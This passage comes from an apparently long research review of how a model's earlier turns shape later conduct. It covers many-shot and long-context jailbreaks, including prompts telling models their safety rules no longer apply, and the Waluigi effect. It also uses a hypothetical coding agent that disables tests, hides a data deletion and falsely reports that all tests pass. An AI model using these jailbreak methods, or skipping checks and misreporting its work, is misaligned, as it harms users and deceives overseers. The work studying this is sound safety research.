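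Adding harmless examples had little effect in some models. GPT-5.4 gave harmful answers 29.2% of the time after four harmful text examples, and 28.6% of the time when four harmless examples were added. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, the same addition lowered the rate from 37.6% to 30.1%. All of these models accept images as well as text, no test used more than twelve examples, and the final request was itself an adversarial input, so the setting is quite unlike an agent's ordinary work.

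Zhang and colleagues also looked for the two modes inside Qwen3-VL-8B. They clustered the model's internal states from different contexts, and two clusters described the data better than one, three or four. This result is consistent with a safe mode and a harmful mode, but it could equally reflect the kinds of context the researchers gave the model.

### The Waluigi effect

A much more pessimistic argument based on the same picture spread in 2023 as the "Waluigi effect", named after the mischievous double of Nintendo's Luigi. A description of a well-behaved assistant fits both an assistant that really is well behaved and one that is pretending. The pretender also acts well most of the time, so good conduct is only weak evidence against it. A truly well-behaved assistant never breaks the rules, so a single bad act shows that the assistant isn't one. On this argument, the conversation can move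 from good to bad but not back, and will end up bad if it goes on long enough.

The odds calculation supports the first half of this, since a bad act is stronger evidence than a good one by a factor of about 22 in the illustration. But weak evidence adds up, as the fifty harmless turns show. The premise that a well-behaved assistant never breaks a rule is also too strong, because it makes the ratio for a harmful turn infinite. A generally honest coding agent might still skip a test because it misread the instructions. If that happens on even 1% of turns, one harmful turn multiplies the odds by 10, and later good turns can bring them back down. Some good acts are also strong evidence, such as restoring the skipped test and telling the user about it, which a pretender would be much less likely to do.

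The conclusion doesn't follow even if the premise is true. Suppose a well-behaved assistant never misbehaves, a pretender misbehaves on 10% of turns, and the odds of a pretender start at 1 to 10,000. A bad act can then occur only if the speaker was a pretender from the start. However long the conversation lasts, the chance of ever seeing a bad act is about 1 in 10,000, because each good turn makes it less likely that the speaker is a pretender.

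A finite context window partly restores the argument. If the context holds only the last fifty turns, good conduct can't lower the odds of a pretender below about 1 in 1.9 million, so an endless conversation would eventually turn bad. At these rates, that would take around 19 million turns.

The same reasoning gives a more general result about self-written history. Suppose a model produces each turn $x$ exactly as often as it predicts it, and then updates by Bayes' rule. Its average probability for the rule-breaker after the turn is

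$$\sum_x P(x)\,P(B \mid x) = \sum_x P(B)\,P(x \mid B) = P(B),$$

which is what it was before. A harmful turn raises the probability a lot but is rare, a harmless turn lowers it a little and is common, and the two cancel. Over many sessions, then, the average rate of harmful turns would be the same at step 400 as at step 1, provided that the agent's situation stays the same. The harmful turns would just bunch together, with more of them in sessions that had one early and fewer in the rest.

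An attacker gets around this result by writing turns that the model would almost never have produced. Each invented example is a large surprise that nothing cancels. Inference about the speaker could therefore explain many-shot jailbreaking without implying that accidental harm leads to more harm.

Harm could escalate through inference alone only if the model overreacted to its own turns. If $K$ were 2 in the illustration with rates of 10% and 1%, the average odds of the rule-breaker would grow by about 80% on the first turn instead of staying level. Arora and colleagues fitted values of $K$ below 0.2 in every case for harmful behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests underreaction, if anything. But the researchers supplied those examples, and $K$ is hard to interpret separately from the other terms.

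### Copying

A model can copy a pattern without inferring who is speaking. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described how two attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between positions in the text, can together continue a sequence that appeared earlier. The first head marks each token with the identity of the token before it. The second, called the induction head, uses these marks to find the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and raises their probability of coming next. If "A B" appeared earlier and the text reaches "A" again, the two heads make "B" more likely.

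Looser versions of this mechanism could match on meaning instead of exact words. If the coding agent gets another failure report like the one at step 40, the command that skipped the test would then be a likely continuation. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" showed that induction heads do this kind of pattern matching in small attention-only models, but its evidence for larger models was mostly correlational.

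Copying can reinforce itself. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a sentence because each repetition adds another copy to the context for the model to continue from, which makes the sentence even more likely to appear again. This happens without an attacker, and the effect doesn't cancel out on average as it does with exact inference. A choice, such as skipping a test, may or may not reinforce itself in the same way as a string of words.

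Copying can't easily explain why bad examples sometimes affect unrelated topics. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, showed a Gemini model eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports and then asked it about other things. The rate of seriously misaligned replies stayed below 1% when the advice appeared as documents to consult, but was about 30 percentage points higher when the same advice appeared as an assistant's earlier answers to questions. The gap persisted on 35 questions with no connection to money, danger, medicine or crime, including ones about wishes and philosophy. The examples contained no answers to these questions for the model to copy.

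The contrast with documents fits inference too, since a document tells the model little about the assistant. But it also fits a simpler explanation, that the prompt's layout acts as a request to continue in the same way. When Liu and colleagues presented the financial advice as a log of an assistant's past answers, with no request to continue, only 3.9% of replies were misaligned. Explicitly asking the model to keep to the same style raised the figure to 52.3%. The same request raised the figure for documents even more, from 0% to 68%. A record of bad answers therefore had little effect without some cue to continue it, at least inside a user's message.

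The effect of the examples' source also varied by model. With genuine multi-turn histories, Grok 4.1 largely resisted continuing bad advice that arrived as a tool's output, as one would expect if the model uses the examples to infer what the assistant is like. Gemini continued the bad advice whether it came from the assistant or from a tool. Several other proprietary and open-weight models showed no difference between examples and documents.

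### Internal traits

A model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes it. Many traits seem to correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. Chen and colleagues introduced an automated method in 2025 for finding such directions, which they call persona vectors, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) adapts it to 53 traits in open-weight models. One instruction gets the model to show a trait, such as dishonesty, and a contrasting instruction gets it to avoid the trait. The vector is the difference between the average activations in the two sets of responses:

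$$v = \text{mean activation with the trait} - \text{mean activation without it}$$

Adding this vector to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the vectors are also useful for monitoring. For the coding agent, one could measure how far its activations point in the direction of dishonesty before and after step 40. If the measurement rises with each disabled test and stays high through harmless work, the agent is carrying forward a general trait, not just a habit of skipping tests.

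Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, connected such directions with the number of examples. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 yes-or-no answers in keeping with a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one, and also pushed its activations towards or away from that persona, which is known as steering. Their equation for the log-odds of an answer that matches the persona is

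$$L = am + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $m$ is the strength of the steering, $b$ is the starting log-odds and $N$ is the number of examples. Examples add evidence and steering shifts the starting point, so one can substitute for the other. The exponent makes each further example count for less, much as in GPT-5.4's results above.

Suppose that $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, the persona becomes the more likely source of the next answer at 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers this crossover to 16 examples, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64. Near the crossover, a small change in the number of examples or the steering can sharply alter the model's behaviour.

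The equation fitted very well. For steering strengths that Bigelow and colleagues had left out of the fit, its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, averaged over five personas. Its predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual ones. These tests covered new steering strengths but not new personas, and used only yes-or-no answers.

It's less clear whether harmful examples move the model along the same direction as steering. Their effects on the final probabilities could add up even if they act through different parts of the model. Steering vectors that the researchers computed from prompts with several examples had a weaker effect than vectors from a single question, after both were scaled to equal length. This doesn't fit easily with a shared direction, and the researchers call it counter-intuitive and don't explain it. In some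 models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

The equation also fits cases where no character is involved. In another test, the examples gave financial news scrambled labels, so that positive news might be labelled neutral, and the model learned the scrambled labels along a similar curve. An S-shaped curve for harmful behaviour therefore doesn't show that the model has inferred a bad character, since it might have learned a rule for answering instead.

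### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations can all be true at once. Bayes' rule describes a calculation, a trait direction may be where the model stores the result, and attention heads may perform part of the calculation. But each explanation leads to different expectations about the coding agent.

Suppose that after disabling three tests, the agent accidentally deletes some data and could hide this from the user. A dishonest trait or an inferred rule-breaker would make it more likely to hide the deletion, but copying wouldn't, because no earlier turn shows the agent hiding one. The results so far are mixed. The reckless advice in Liu and colleagues' experiment affected answers to unrelated questions, but Anil and colleagues' discrimination examples didn't carry over to deception.

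Compaction would be another useful experiment. If the software replaces the first 300 steps with a summary that mentions three skipped tests, the context still shows how the assistant behaved but no longer contains the commands themselves. An agent that was copying those commands should improve, while one that had inferred a rule-breaking character should change much less.

The plain odds calculation multiplies one factor per turn, so it gives the same result whatever order the turns come in. But in Dai and Patel's experiments, harmful examples had the most influence just before the request. A copying mechanism that favours recent text could explain this. So could inference that allows for a change of speaker partway through, which would make older turns weaker evidence.

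For accidental harm, the most important difference between copying and exact inference is in the average rate of harmful turns across many sessions. Copying can raise that average with each step. Exact inference can't raise it when the agent writes its own history in a stable situation, although harmful turns would still cluster in some sessions. A lasting cause, such as a contradictory test, would produce the same clustering. A rising average in a fixed setting would therefore be better evidence that harmful turns make later ones more likely, provided that length alone doesn't explain the rise.

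## Whether the harmful content or the length does the work

Every harmful example also lengthens the prompt, so length alone might explain some of the rise that Anil and colleagues measured. The failure of their discrimination examples is evidence against this, but they didn't set out to test the question. Later experiments that did test it produced conflicting results.

### The same curve in a small open model

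Ackerman and Panickssery repeated the measurements on the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 0 to 48 examples, in steps of two, with 100 target questions per dataset. With examples from three sources, the NLL of the harmful answer fell roughly along a straight line on logarithmic axes, as the power law predicts.

The model also wrote its own answers, which two other models judged. These are the shares of replies that the judges found inappropriate, as a range where they differed:

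| Examples of | No examples | 4 examples | Longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, set 1 | 5–8% | 4–7% | 44–46% |
| Harmful answers, set 2 | 1% | 6–7% | 29% |
| Harmful answers, set 3 | 1–2% | 3% | 21–22% |
| Insults | 2% | 42% | 96–97% |

The longest prompt had 48 examples, except in the third set, where only 28 fit. As with Claude 2.0, a few examples had little effect on harmful requests but a large effect on insults. The lines fitted to the NLL show a much smaller effect. On the insult data the slope was −0.013, so the average NLL per token fell by at most about 3% each time the number of examples doubled.

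The study also contains a control, though it was meant to check that a fine-tuned version of the model still behaved normally. Ackerman and Panickssery built long conversations from the same questions, but with refusals for the harmful requests and friendly replies for the ordinary ones. After these, the judges found 98% to 100% of the original model's replies appropriate. These conversations weren't the same length as the harmful ones, since a refusal is usually shorter than a harmful answer, but it's hard to see how that difference could raise the insult rate from 2% or less to 96%. All of these prompts fitted into 8,192 tokens, and up to that length the harmful content seems to account for nearly all of the effect in this model.

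### Filling 128,000 tokens with anything

The main challenge to the conditioning account comes from experiments with much longer prompts. Kim and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with up to 128,000 tokens of context, the most these models support. They chose 50 harmful requests that models reliably refused when asked directly. Before each request, they filled the context with harmful questions and answers, harmless ones, an even mixture of the two, essays, or meaningless Latin-like text, which was written either as question-and-answer pairs or as continuous text. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the model had complied, and ran each experiment five times with the examples in a different order.

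In most of these runs, the prompt also began with an instruction telling the model that its safety rules no longer applied. With that instruction in place, the models complied with these shares of the requests at the full 128,000 tokens:

| Model | Harmful pairs | Mixed pairs | Harmless pairs | Meaningless pairs | Essays | Meaningless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85% | 68% | 33% | 76% | 15% | 95% |
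| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 0% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 2% | 5% | 9% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87% | 50% | 71% | 10% | 68% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 14% | 1% | 4% | 12% | 16% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4% | 13% | 3% | 3% | 9% | 7% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that context length is the main factor and that content matters little, but the table supports a weaker claim. Harmless or meaningless filler can be enough to make a model comply, since the larger Llama 3.1 model complied with 95% of the requests after nothing but dummy text. However, harmful pairs led to more compliance than harmless ones in the two models that complied most often, and the other four models resisted most requests whatever came before them.

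At shorter lengths, some Llama results are the opposite of what a conditioning account would predict. The 70B model complied with 90% of the requests after eight harmless pairs, compared with 4% after eight harmful pairs.

To separate length from the number of examples, the researchers built three sets of harmful pairs that each filled the context, with 128 long pairs, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. At full length, the 70B model complied with 88% of requests after the long pairs, 85% after the medium ones and 80% after the short ones, so a sixteenfold difference in the number of examples hardly mattered. Compliance varied far more when the number of examples was fixed at 128. It was 88% with long pairs, which filled the context, 4% with medium pairs, which took up about 32,000 tokens, and 68% with short pairs, which took up about 8,000.

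Length therefore predicts the high rates at the end of the range much better than the number of examples does, but it predicts poorly in the middle. At about 8,000 tokens, the same model complied with 68% of the requests after 128 short pairs but 2% after 32 medium ones. Kim and colleagues describe this as a shift in the point where the attack starts to weaken, but the contexts were about the same length, so length leaves much of the 66-point gap unexplained.

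### The three-phase curve

With the instruction to ignore safety rules, the success rate often rises after one or two examples, falls as more are added, and jumps again near the maximum length. Llama 3.1 70B shows all three phases clearly with medium-length harmful pairs:

| Examples | Approximate tokens | Plain instruction | Instruction to ignore safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 3% |
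| 1 | 256 | 0% | 47% |
| 2 | 512 | 0% | 49% |
| 4 | 1,024 | 0% | 34% |
| 8 | 2,048 | 0% | 4% |
| 64 | 16,000 | 2% | 1% |
| 256 | 64,000 | 4% | 4% |
| 512 | 128,000 | 78% | 85% |

The early peak disappears with the plain instruction, which only asks the model to be a helpful chatbot. The first phase therefore seems to reflect the malicious instruction, which works better after a few examples of an assistant answering questions. This would also explain why harmless pairs help at short lengths, since they too show an assistant answering whatever it is asked.

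The second phase may then occur because the same instruction loses influence as more text separates it from the final request. Kim and colleagues instead connect this phase to the general decline in performance on long inputs. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that handles long inputs poorly may also lose track of a bad instruction.

Neither explains the final jump, which happens even with the plain instruction, though not in every model. With harmful pairs and the plain instruction at 128,000 tokens, Qwen 2.5 7B complied with 92% of the requests, the 14B version with 22%, the 72B version with 4%, and the two smaller Llama models with none. The jump comes at the edge of what these models can read, so it may reflect how close they are to their limit rather than the number of tokens. A transcript of 128,000 tokens is far from the limit of a model with a million-token window.

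The experiment also doesn't show whether 128,000 tokens of clean text would make these models comply when nobody has told them to ignore their rules, which is the comparison that matters most for accidental conditioning. The detailed results for harmless and meaningless filler all come from prompts with the malicious instruction.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement with Anil and colleagues comes from the choice of measure. Kim and colleagues counted successful attacks and compared this measure with negative log-likelihood (NLL) in an appendix. In Llama 3.1 8B, the NLL of harmful answers fell steadily as examples accumulated, while the success rate stayed close to zero at most lengths. However, Anil and colleagues also found rising rates of harmful answers in Claude 2.0, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole disagreement.

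It can't explain the opposite results on the same Llama model. Ackerman and Panickssery used 48 harmful examples and got harmful answers to between 29% and 46% of requests on two datasets. Kim and colleagues used the plain instruction with 1 to 512 harmful examples and got no harmful answers.

The choice of target requests probably contributed, since Kim and colleagues kept only the ones that models clearly refused. The format may matter more. Chat models mark the user's and assistant's turns with special tokens, which Ackerman and Panickssery used for their examples. When they replaced these tokens with made-up labels, the attack failed, and the judges found at least 99% of the model's replies to harmful requests appropriate. Kim and colleagues appear to have marked the speakers with ordinary words, which would make their prompts more like the ones that failed. But Anil and colleagues found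 that unusual labels made their insult attack slightly stronger, so the failure may be specific to a small model. The result with real tokens is the relevant one for the coding agent, because the software uses them to record the agent's own turns.

Anil and colleagues had a model without safety training write new harmful answers to use as examples, while Kim and colleagues relied mostly on public datasets. Unlike Anil and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage from mixing topics, and they suggest that the attack may need harmful examples the model hasn't seen before. If developers use the same public datasets in safety training, the examples may work partly as a warning. An agent's own misconduct is new text and probably doesn't resemble a public list of harmful requests.

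Some evidence suggests that safety training changed how Llama responds to these examples. Kim and colleagues tested the 8B model before instruction tuning and found that harmful pairs made it more vulnerable while harmless pairs didn't. After tuning, it resisted the harmful pairs better but became more vulnerable to the harmless ones. They also note that Meta reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot jailbreaking. The weak effect of harmful examples in the tuned model may therefore reflect both a tendency to continue the pattern and a learned response to an obvious attack, and comparing success rates shows only the net result.

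The results for Gemini 1.5 Pro fit the conditioning account better. The model complied with 31% of requests after 512 different harmful pairs, 3% after a single harmless pair repeated 512 times, and 1% after a single harmful pair repeated 512 times. All three prompts were long, so length alone can't explain the difference. Variety may explain more of it than harmfulness, since the repeated harmful pair produced no more compliance than the harmless one.

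The highest rates are somewhat uncertain because of how the judge scored replies. The judge was told that the requests were almost always harmful and that a model which agreed had probably given a harmful response. A model confused by 128,000 tokens of dummy text might agree and write something useless, which the judge could then count as harmful. The judge was 96% accurate on a test sample, but it may be less accurate on the odd replies that very long prompts can produce.

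### Length in newer models

More recent studies confirm that length can matter without any harmful examples, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model. Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* that long contexts can lower refusal rates even when everything in them is harmless.

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents, which are closer to the coding agent's case. It gave them harmful tasks that require several tool calls and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, about as much text as the coding agent has produced by step 400. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. GPT-5 refused very often at every length tested. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10% at 200,000 tokens according to the abstract, but the main text says it halved.

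The agents also became worse at their tasks, so fewer refusals didn't mean more harm. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks dropped to zero at 200,000 tokens, and its score on harmful ones fell sharply too. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the additional refusals had nothing to do with safety training. Either a rise or a fall in refusals can therefore mislead, so a test of a long-running agent should also measure whether it can still do ordinary work.

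Performance held up better when the padding came before the task description than when it came between the description and the work. A coding agent is usually in the second situation, because its task appears near the start of the transcript and everything it has done since comes between that task and its next action.

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of length alone on 15 models from 2024 and 2025. As a control in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, they placed an openly harmful request inside a long text. On average, the models handled 100% of these requests safely with no surrounding text, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each handled 100% safely with the longest text. Gemini 3 Flash fell to 72% at 16,000 tokens and 55% at 64,000.

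A response counts as unsafe in these figures only if it fully carries out the request, so they may miss partial help. They also stop at 64,000 tokens, half the length at which the Llama and Qwen models became much less safe. Even so, a large loss of safety from length alone looks like a weakness of particular models, at least when the request is openly harmful. Skipping a failing test is less obviously wrong, and a model may be less consistent about avoiding it.

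Harmful content can also have a large effect when length is held constant. In an experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Liu and colleagues matched each piece of reckless advice with safe advice of the same length, to within two words. When they asked the model to continue in the same style, 54% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after the reckless advice and none were after the safe advice, a difference that length cannot explain. These contexts held only eight items, and in longer series the effect weakened as the model refused more often. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no such sensitivity to how the advice was framed.

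### A control of equal length

If length alone can make a model less safe, a rising rate of misconduct in long sessions is weak evidence of conditioning on earlier harmful turns. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that in conversations with a persistent hostile user, simulated by another model, the share of safe replies fell from nearly all at the start to about 45% by the eleventh exchange. After 30 to 40 exchanges, at least half of the user's messages were safe for much of the remaining conversation, but the assistant's replies stayed less safe than the user's messages. Something earlier in the conversation was presumably still affecting the assistant. It could have been its own unsafe replies, the user's earlier requests or the conversation's length, and the paper states that its results don't single out accumulated context as the only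 cause.

Statistics alone may not separate the effect of harmful content from the effect of length. *PsychoPass* (2026) trained classifiers on 7,525 conversations, using measurements of how each conversation moved from topic to topic. The number of turns dominated the predictions. When the researchers removed it, another measurement that grows with every turn took its place almost exactly. They recommend reporting results both with and without matching conversations for length, and treating the difference as a sign of how much length distorts the results.

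An experiment can do better with the kind of equal-length control that Sinha and colleagues used for arithmetic errors. It needs three transcripts that end in the same situation: a short clean one, a long clean one, and a long one with harmful turns. If $P$ is the rate of misconduct at the end of each, then

$$P_{\text{long, harmful}} - P_{\text{short, clean}} = (P_{\text{long, clean}} - P_{\text{short, clean}}) + (P_{\text{long, harmful}} - P_{\text{long, clean}}).$$

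The first bracket is the effect of length and the second is the effect of harmful content at that length.

How much of the increase in compliance is attributed to harmful content rather than length depends heavily on which harmless text of equal length serves as the control. In the data for Llama 3.1 70B, compliance rose from 3% with no examples to 85% with 128,000 tokens of harmful pairs, an increase of 82 percentage points. With harmless pairs as the control, length accounts for 30 of those points and harmful content for 52. With essays, length accounts for only 12. With meaningless text, length accounts for 92, which leaves minus 10 for harmful content.

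The best filler for the coding agent is therefore ordinary, honest work by the same agent, with similar tool calls and results. Padding with essays or random tokens would test how the model copes with strange input. The replacement turns should also keep whatever later steps depend on. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced models' earlier replies in ordinary tasks with the word "Acknowledged". In 264 conversations, this raised the final score by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeating the word to match the length of each original reply raised the score almost as much, by 0.068, so the benefit came from removing the models' earlier replies, not from shortening the conversation. But across a larger set of conversations, the short replacement lowered scores on coding tasks by 0.133, presumably because the earlier replies contained code that the model still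 needed.

Matching transcripts by length also doesn't control how thinly the harmful turns are spread. Three disabled tests are a larger share of a 20,000-token transcript than of a 200,000-token one, so comparing the two changes both the length and the share. *LongGuard* (2026) addresses a similar problem in tests of safety classifiers, which are models that check text for harmful content. One set of inputs places a harmful passage in harmless text of increasing length. Another fills the same lengths with copies of the harmful passage, so the harmful share stays at 100%. Researchers could lengthen an agent's transcript either by adding only honest steps or by adding honest and harmful steps in a constant ratio, and compare each version with a fully honest transcript of the same length.

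## How models respond to their own earlier mistakes

Ordinary mistakes are easier to study than harmful turns. A sum is either right or wrong, so grading it takes no judgment, and a researcher can replace a wrong answer in the transcript with the right one and change almost nothing else. These experiments show that models often make more mistakes when their context already contains some, even without an attacker or harmful content. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning.

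### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues chose a task so simple that a model couldn't fail it for lack of knowledge or a plan. The prompt has a dictionary giving each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model must look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with only the new total.

In the first experiment, all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models except the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If a model gets each turn right with constant probability $p$, its chance of completing $H$ turns without a mistake is $p^H$, which falls to one half at

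$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

At 99% accuracy per turn, the chance of having made no mistakes takes 69 turns to fall below one half. For these models, it fell below one half within 15 turns, which implies an average accuracy of about 95.5% or less per turn. Their accuracy was nearly perfect on the first turn but fell in later ones, which explains the low average. They were almost perfect at lookup alone and at addition alone, so the errors seem to come from doing both while keeping track of the total.

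Accuracy could fall because the transcript gets longer or because it contains more wrong totals. To separate these two causes, the researchers wrote the model's earlier replies themselves, keeping the format the same and choosing what share would be wrong, and then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Any loss of accuracy after an all-correct history must come from length, and any further loss as the share of wrong replies rises must come from the mistakes.

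Both effects appeared in the results. Larger models lost less accuracy to length, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a corrected history. But their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong replies rose, so greater size did not prevent self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better at predicting what is likely to come next, which after a long run of wrong totals is another wrong total. This resembles the inference about the speaker described earlier, except that the speaker here is careless rather than rule-breaking.

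If mistakes in the context reduce accuracy, a model with fewer of them in its context should do better. In a test with Gemma 3 12B, the researchers kept only the most recent turns, and the fewer they kept, the longer the model stayed accurate. Because this also shortens the context, the test alone can't show whether the improvement came from fewer mistakes or a shorter context. Dropping old turns works here only because the next total depends solely on the last total and the new word. A coding agent usually needs more of its history.

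### Carrying an error forward

One wrong total makes all the later totals wrong, even if the model does every later addition perfectly. Sinha and colleagues score a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to the previous total, whether or not that total was right, so their measure counts only new mistakes.

An experiment in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* shows what happens when a model just carries an error forward. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a list of 400 records. For each record, it had to add two numbers, flag the record if it had appeared before, and write a counter that went up by one. The model's replies stayed in its history. The counter was correct at all 8,000 steps across 20 runs.

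In a follow-up, at about step 100, the experimenter added 10 to the counter in one of the model's past replies. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number and still had not corrected it 20 steps later. When the experimenter put a reminder of the true count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

The counter was wrong in these runs, but the model still correctly added one each time. Similarly, the coding agent could trust its own false report that all tests pass and build on it for the next 300 steps. That would be harmful, but it is different from disabling a second test because the transcript shows the agent disabling the first. A study that counts every bad outcome late in a session would not separate these two behaviors.

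The same work suggests that mistakes can become more common without self-conditioning. Qwen3-8B got worse at spotting repeated records late in the session, even at steps with no earlier mistake of any kind in the history. At those steps, the error rate rose from 3 in 2,682 before step 200 to 5 in 385 afterwards, and a second machine gave similar figures. There were very few errors, but earlier mistakes can't have caused them. The growing list of records to remember is a more likely cause, along with length. Inserting a block of irrelevant text before each message also made the counter fail in all 20 runs, with no planted errors.

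### Thinking before answering

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues let Qwen3 models reason in writing before each answer. The models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same regardless of what share of their earlier replies was wrong, even when all of them were.

The researchers offer two explanations. First, these models were trained to think using reinforcement learning, which rewards them for getting the task right and may weaken their tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. Second, the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may approach each new turn more independently. In the reasoning that the researchers read, the models didn't refer to their earlier answers. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the thinking models were trained this way and also had their earlier reasoning removed.

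Asking Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, without the special training, did not stop mistakes in the history from making them less accurate. A fair test was hard to set up because changing only the final answer in an earlier turn leaves correct reasoning above a wrong result, so the researchers used a program to write faulty reasoning to match. When they instead removed the earlier reasoning, the models soon stopped reasoning at all. This is perhaps the result most relevant to the coding agent, because the models followed the pattern in their earlier replies instead of an explicit instruction to reason.

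Prompting models at each turn to verify their previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, gave mixed results. It helped the Gemma 3 models early on, but the checks used so much context that the models ran out sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

Thinking also protects models less when the earlier mistake concerns the problem they are working on now. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 reasoning models on mathematics, science, code and puzzles. Each model solved the problems with nothing else in the context, and then again with one or two wrong solutions in the prompt and an instruction to check them first. Most open-weight models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on the mathematics problems, and some lost much more. These are the shares of correct answers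 on 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition:

| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% | 83% |
| Nemotron-32B | 78% | 62% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% | 21% |

Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. On a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, their new attempts were still structurally closer to the wrong solution than attempts made without that solution in context. Cheng and colleagues found that when the models had correctly judged the solution to be wrong, the Nemotron models mostly recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its usual accuracy.

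Thinking models from Qwen3-32B's family were immune in the running-sum experiment, so the difference probably lies in the task. Each turn of the running sum involves a new word and a short calculation that the model can do afresh. By contrast, a failed solution to a hard problem offers a plausible route to the answer the model is looking for, and the model may follow part of it even after rejecting its conclusion. A coding agent facing another failing test is an intermediate case, since the test is new but the same shortcut is available.

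Most of these wrong solutions came from other models. In a further test, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, with its previous attempt in the prompt each time. Its accuracy fell from round to round, whereas a majority vote over independent attempts improved it.

### Repeating the same mistake

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) used a simpler design. They asked a model the same question several times, wrote the same wrong answer into every reply but the last, and let the model write the last one itself. The user never objected to the wrong answers.

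GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all did worse after wrong replies earlier in the conversation. On coding problems, their accuracy fell by an average of 36% after five wrong replies. On problems about shapes and space, wrong replies lowered it by 37%. Three small open-weight models did worse with almost every added mistake. Averaged over six sets of multiple-choice questions, their accuracy fell by 10% to 42% after one mistake and by 24% to 62% after five.

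The models often repeated the specific mistakes in their context rather than just getting confused. On graduate-level science questions with four options, Nam and colleagues measured how often a wrong choice was the same one as in the context. Random choice among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. For seven open-weight models, the share was 45% to 87% after two wrong replies, 65% to 94% after five and 75% to 99% after ten. The paper's statement that over 75% of wrong choices repeat the mistake holds for every model only after ten. The researchers had picked the wrong options at random, so the models were often repeating mistakes they would have been unlikely to make themselves.

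How well a model could answer a question on its own did little to predict whether it would resist repeating an earlier mistake. Correct earlier answers also made models more likely to settle on one option, so models seem to be drawn towards whatever the assistant has already said, right or wrong. The proprietary models showed the same tendency on controversial questions, which have no simple right or wrong answer. They switched sides in 28% of answers when one of their earlier replies took the opposite view, in 18% when the user did, and in under 5% when neither did.

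The design is a weak test of spontaneous repetition because a user who repeats a question without comment may seem to want the same answer. A failed tool call is less ambiguous, because the error message shows the agent that the call didn't work. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. He wrote a faulty call into each model's transcript, followed by the error message, and compared the probability of that exact call before and after.

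The failed call became more likely in every model. Among four possible calls, including the correct one, its average probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When each model wrote its most probable next action, it repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases on average, ranging from 0% in two models to 43% in the smallest.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one that only confirmed receipt of the call. This splits the change in the call's log-probability into two parts:

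$$\text{total change} = \text{effect of the call's text} + \text{effect of learning that it failed}.$$

For the largest model, the total was 13.9, of which 11.7 came from the text and 2.2 from the news that the call had failed. The latter figure should be negative if the model learns from the error message. Across the models, about 83% of the total came from the text. Two failures of the same call raised its probability further, as did an error message that quoted the call. An instruction not to repeat failed calls made almost no difference. These results all suggest copying, as does the finding that larger models within a family copied less.

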